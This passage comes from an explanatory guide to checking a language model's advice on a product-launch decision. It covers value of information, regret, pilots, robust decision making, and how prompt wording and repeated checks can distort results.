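A colleague should check that the versions mean the same thing. "The average customer makes five yearly payments" looks like another way of saying that 80% stay each year, but it also fits a product that loses many customers in the first year and keeps the rest for much longer. Even careful rewriting can introduce faults. When two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten Reddit disputes, 94% passed every check, and the rest had minor faults such as an awkwardly placed sentence or a shift in tone.

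For the final brief, it makes sense to write "80% of customers stay and 20% leave" and to reverse the order in some runs. Stating both figures should work better than telling the model to ignore the wording.

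## What should be done when a recommendation fails?

The company may still be right to spend the money after a failed test. If an objection has survived checking, the finance director needs to correct the brief. If the reversal point is close, she may need better data, a smaller first step or a different option. If the model's advice is unstable, she should ignore its recommendation and decide by other means.

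### Correcting the brief

Suppose the sales records confirm the objection about existing customers, so the average margin is $560 instead of $600. The launch would then lose about $144,000, so the results from the old brief no longer apply. She should change fact 4, save the new brief and rerun both tests in new sessions.

Only the corrected fact belongs in the brief. If she pastes in the opposing case as well, every later session will start with up to 400 words of argument against launching.

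An objection may also suggest a new option, which needs its own calculation. Here, the obvious remedy of selling subscriptions only to people who don't already buy the one-off version would cut the number of customers at launch from 1,000 to 800 and increase the loss to about $450,000. An existing buyer who switches still adds $400 a year in new margin, which over time more than covers the $1,000 cost of winning them. Raising the price by $12 a year would work better, bringing the launch back to about break-even if it drove nobody away.

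The rest of the example assumes that the records showed no lost sales, so the margin is still $600.

### What would a wrong choice cost?

A decision can be fragile without risking a large loss. The two options are equally good at 78.5% retention, so launching loses little if retention is slightly lower. If the company launches and retention turns out to be 78%, it loses about $114,000, but at 70% it loses about $1.47 million.

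*Regret* is the amount lost by choosing the worse option instead of the better one. Keeping the money can cause regret too. If retention would have been 83%, a company that didn't launch has missed out on about $1.14 million, although this loss never appears in its accounts.

Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, warn that looking only at the probability that a decision will change can make it seem much more sensitive than it is, because the change often makes little difference to the payoff.

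Felli and Hazen's *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999) gives an example from cancer treatment. An earlier analysis had found that surgery followed by radiation was the best option, worth 108 extra weeks of life after adjusting for quality, and had judged this choice sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen estimated that learning any one of the five exactly would add less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks (about nine days). The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the earlier analysis had not identified as sensitive. These estimates are approximate because Felli and Hazen based the plausible range for each input partly on informal comments in the original paper.

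The company could also decide in advance how small a difference it can ignore. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (Hopkins, 2025) compares the expected benefit of acting with a "smallest important net benefit" that the user sets. Nobody has validated this framework empirically, but a similar threshold would be useful here. If a $50,000 difference doesn't matter to the company, it can stop investigating once neither choice could plausibly cost it more than that.

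### Is better data worth buying?

Suppose the finance director has narrowed retention to two equally likely rates, 77% and 83%. She can calculate how much knowing the true rate before deciding would be worth.

| Plan | Net value at 77% | Net value at 83% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without knowing the rate | −$319,000 | +$1,139,000 | +$410,000 |
| Learn the rate, then choose | $0 | +$1,139,000 | +$570,000 |

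The difference of about $160,000 is the *expected value of perfect information*. Felli and Hazen (1999) also express it as the chance that the information changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. Here the information changes the decision only if retention is 77%, so the value is half of $319,000.

Avriel and Williams (1970) describe this value as an upper bound on what any investigation is worth. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville calls the imaginary perfect test a "Cassandra machine", after the Greek prophet, and uses it to rule out real tests that cost more than the perfect one would be worth. A $200,000 pilot is therefore not worth running just to learn the retention rate, although it might be worth running for other reasons, such as finding faults in the product.

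A real pilot is worth less than $160,000 because its result can mislead. In a pilot with 100 customers, the company should cancel the launch only if 76 or fewer stay, because a good launch gains much more than a bad one loses. If the true retention rate is 77%, the company will cancel about 44% of the time, and each cancellation saves $319,000. If the true rate is 83%, it will cancel about 5% of the time, and each cancellation forfeits $1.14 million. On average, the pilot is worth about $45,000. One with 400 customers would be worth about $120,000.

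However, it takes a year to see whether customers stay. If the whole launch, including the $3.6 million payment, has to wait that long, its value in today's money is divided by 1.1. The pilot with 100 customers is then worth only about $3,000, and even perfect information is worth $108,000. Records of similar products would be less precise than a good pilot, but the company could check them this week.

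Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, recommend choosing the sample size that maximises a study's expected benefit minus its cost. If every size costs more than it is worth, the company should decide on the evidence it already has. *Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information* gives the same advice for decisions in health care. Jackson and colleagues also multiply the benefit per person by the number of people a decision affects. Similarly, a pilot could be worth more to a company planning several subscription products.

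Putting a monetary value on learning each input can also change which one to investigate first. In the example of the three protection systems, Straub and colleagues calculated the value of learning the typical peak load and the strength of the cheapest system. Learning the load would change the choice slightly more often (37% of the time against 36%), but learning the strength would be worth more (€459,000 against €336,000). They also separate what a study could reveal from what depends on chance. For example, a pilot can't tell the company whether a competitor will halve its prices in two years.

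### Starting smaller

When better data would cost too much or take too long, the company can look for an option that does reasonably well whichever rate is true. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for finding such options, called robust decision making. Analysts run a computer model of a plan hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, then change it so that it succeeds in more of them. Lempert (2025) says in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

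Lempert and colleagues used the method on a Southern California water agency's 25-year plan. They tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. In about 120 cases, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. Costs were that high only when less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

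They then kept the plan's early steps but added a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This reduced the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water, which left 25. Most of the improvement came from the reviews and corrective action. These results come from a computer model, and the counts don't show how likely each case is.

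The company could similarly launch in one region first. Suppose this costs a quarter as much and brings in a quarter of the customers, and the company launches everywhere else a year later if retention is good enough.

| Option | Net value at 77% | Net value at 83% | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere now | −$319,000 | +$1,139,000 | +$410,000 | $319,000 |
| Keep the money | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,139,000 |
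| Launch in one region first | −$80,000 | +$1,062,000 | +$491,000 | $80,000 |

The last row is too optimistic because it was calculated as if the first year would reveal the exact retention rate, but the region would have only 250 customers at launch. If the company expands only when at least 197 of them stay, the average net value is about $447,000 and the largest regret is about $140,000. Both figures are still better than those for launching everywhere now. But the average advantage is only about $37,000, so duplicated marketing or a second round of legal work could easily cancel it.

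### Setting the model's verdict aside

The finance director should worry most about wrong answers far from the reversal point, because wrong answers near it do little harm when the two options are worth nearly the same. In the invented results from rerunning the brief, the model wrongly advised against launching in seven of 20 runs at 79% retention, so following a single reply would cost about $37,000 on average. At 75% retention it wrongly advised launching in only three of 20 runs, but launching there loses about $694,000, so following a single reply would cost about $104,000 on average.

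If the advice changes there, or changes when only irrelevant wording does, she should stop using the model's verdict. A majority vote over many runs of the same brief reduces the effect of chance but not of the wording, which is the same in every run. She can still use any of the model's objections that survived checking, because their truth doesn't depend on the verdict.

She can rely on the spreadsheet for the launch. For a decision she can't calculate, such as which of two people should run the new product, she could ask someone who has made similar appointments. She should get that person's opinion before mentioning the model's, so that the model's doesn't influence it.

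She could also give the model a narrower task. In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that asking a model directly for a decision under uncertainty can give poor results, and they proposed a structured procedure instead. One of the researchers told USC Today that the model first identifies the important uncertainties, then estimates how likely the different possibilities are. The procedure uses those estimates to choose the action with the greatest benefit.

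For the launch, the model might estimate the chances of 77% and 83% retention, and the spreadsheet would use them to calculate the average result. Launching is better on average unless the chance of 77% retention is above about 78%. If repeated runs put that chance anywhere between 40% and 60%, the decision stays the same. If they range from 60% to 90%, she needs another source, because the estimates fall on both sides of 78%.

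If the answers disagree, she can reasonably rewrite the prompt to fix a specific fault, such as a missing forecast length, provided she then repeats all the controls. If she stops as soon as the model's answer matches her view, she has only found a prompt that produces that answer.

### False alarms from many tests

Each extra test is another chance for a sound recommendation to fail. If a sound recommendation has a 10% chance of failing each of eight independent checks, it has a 57% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9⁸). Checks that depend on the same retention figure tend to fail together, which usually lowers the chance of at least one failure, but that chance could still be far above 10%.

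The rule for passing a recommendation can allow for this. The table compares two rules for rejecting a recommendation, assuming that an unsound one has a 40% chance of failing each check.

| Rule | Sound recommendations rejected | Unsound recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject after one or more failures | 57% | 98% |
| Reject after two or more failures | 19% | 89% |

The second rule rejects far fewer sound recommendations and only slightly fewer unsound ones. It makes sense for noisy checks, such as whether the advice changes with the wording, but not for verified facts. If the sales records prove that the launch would lose money, the recommendation to launch should be rejected even if it passes seven other checks.

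Repeating a failed check until it passes makes an unsound recommendation more likely to be accepted. Even if a check fails an unsound recommendation 80% of the time, that recommendation has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. People who want to launch will be tempted to repeat failed checks, and those who oppose it will be tempted to add more.

To prevent both, the finance director should decide on the tests, the ranges and the response to each result before she runs anything:

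> We will test retention from 77% to 83%, growth from 8% to 31% and a delay of up to seven months. We will run each of two wordings 20 times. If a verified fact makes the launch's average net value negative, we will keep the money. If the wordings give significantly different advice, we will ignore the model's verdict. If the recommendation reverses at a value within one of these ranges, we will consider launching in one region first.

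If she later discovers something the plan didn't anticipate, she can change the plan, but she should write down the change and the reason. Testing also takes time, and delaying the whole launch, which has an average net value of $410,000, costs about $3,000 a month. A few days of checking are therefore cheap unless a competitor is about to launch first.

### What can still be wrong after a pass?

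Launching could be a poor choice even if nobody found a serious objection to it and every reversal point were far away, because both tests compare only the options in the brief. For example, licensing the product to another business would be better than launching if it earned the company $500,000 with little risk. Before testing, she could ask colleagues and a model, "What else could the company do with $3.6 million?"

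The goal in the brief may also be wrong. If losing $3.6 million would close the company, the owners could sensibly keep the money even though launching is better on average. The finance director should ask them about this, since a model's recommendation can't reflect their priorities unless somebody includes them in the brief.

Both tests can also miss false facts in the brief and mistakes that different models share. Agreement between advisers doesn't protect against a false assumption they all rely on.

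Lempert and colleagues describe such a case from 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that if the guarantee lapsed and a large attack followed, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners. Lempert and colleagues tried every level of compensation from 0% to 100% and found that almost any level above zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.
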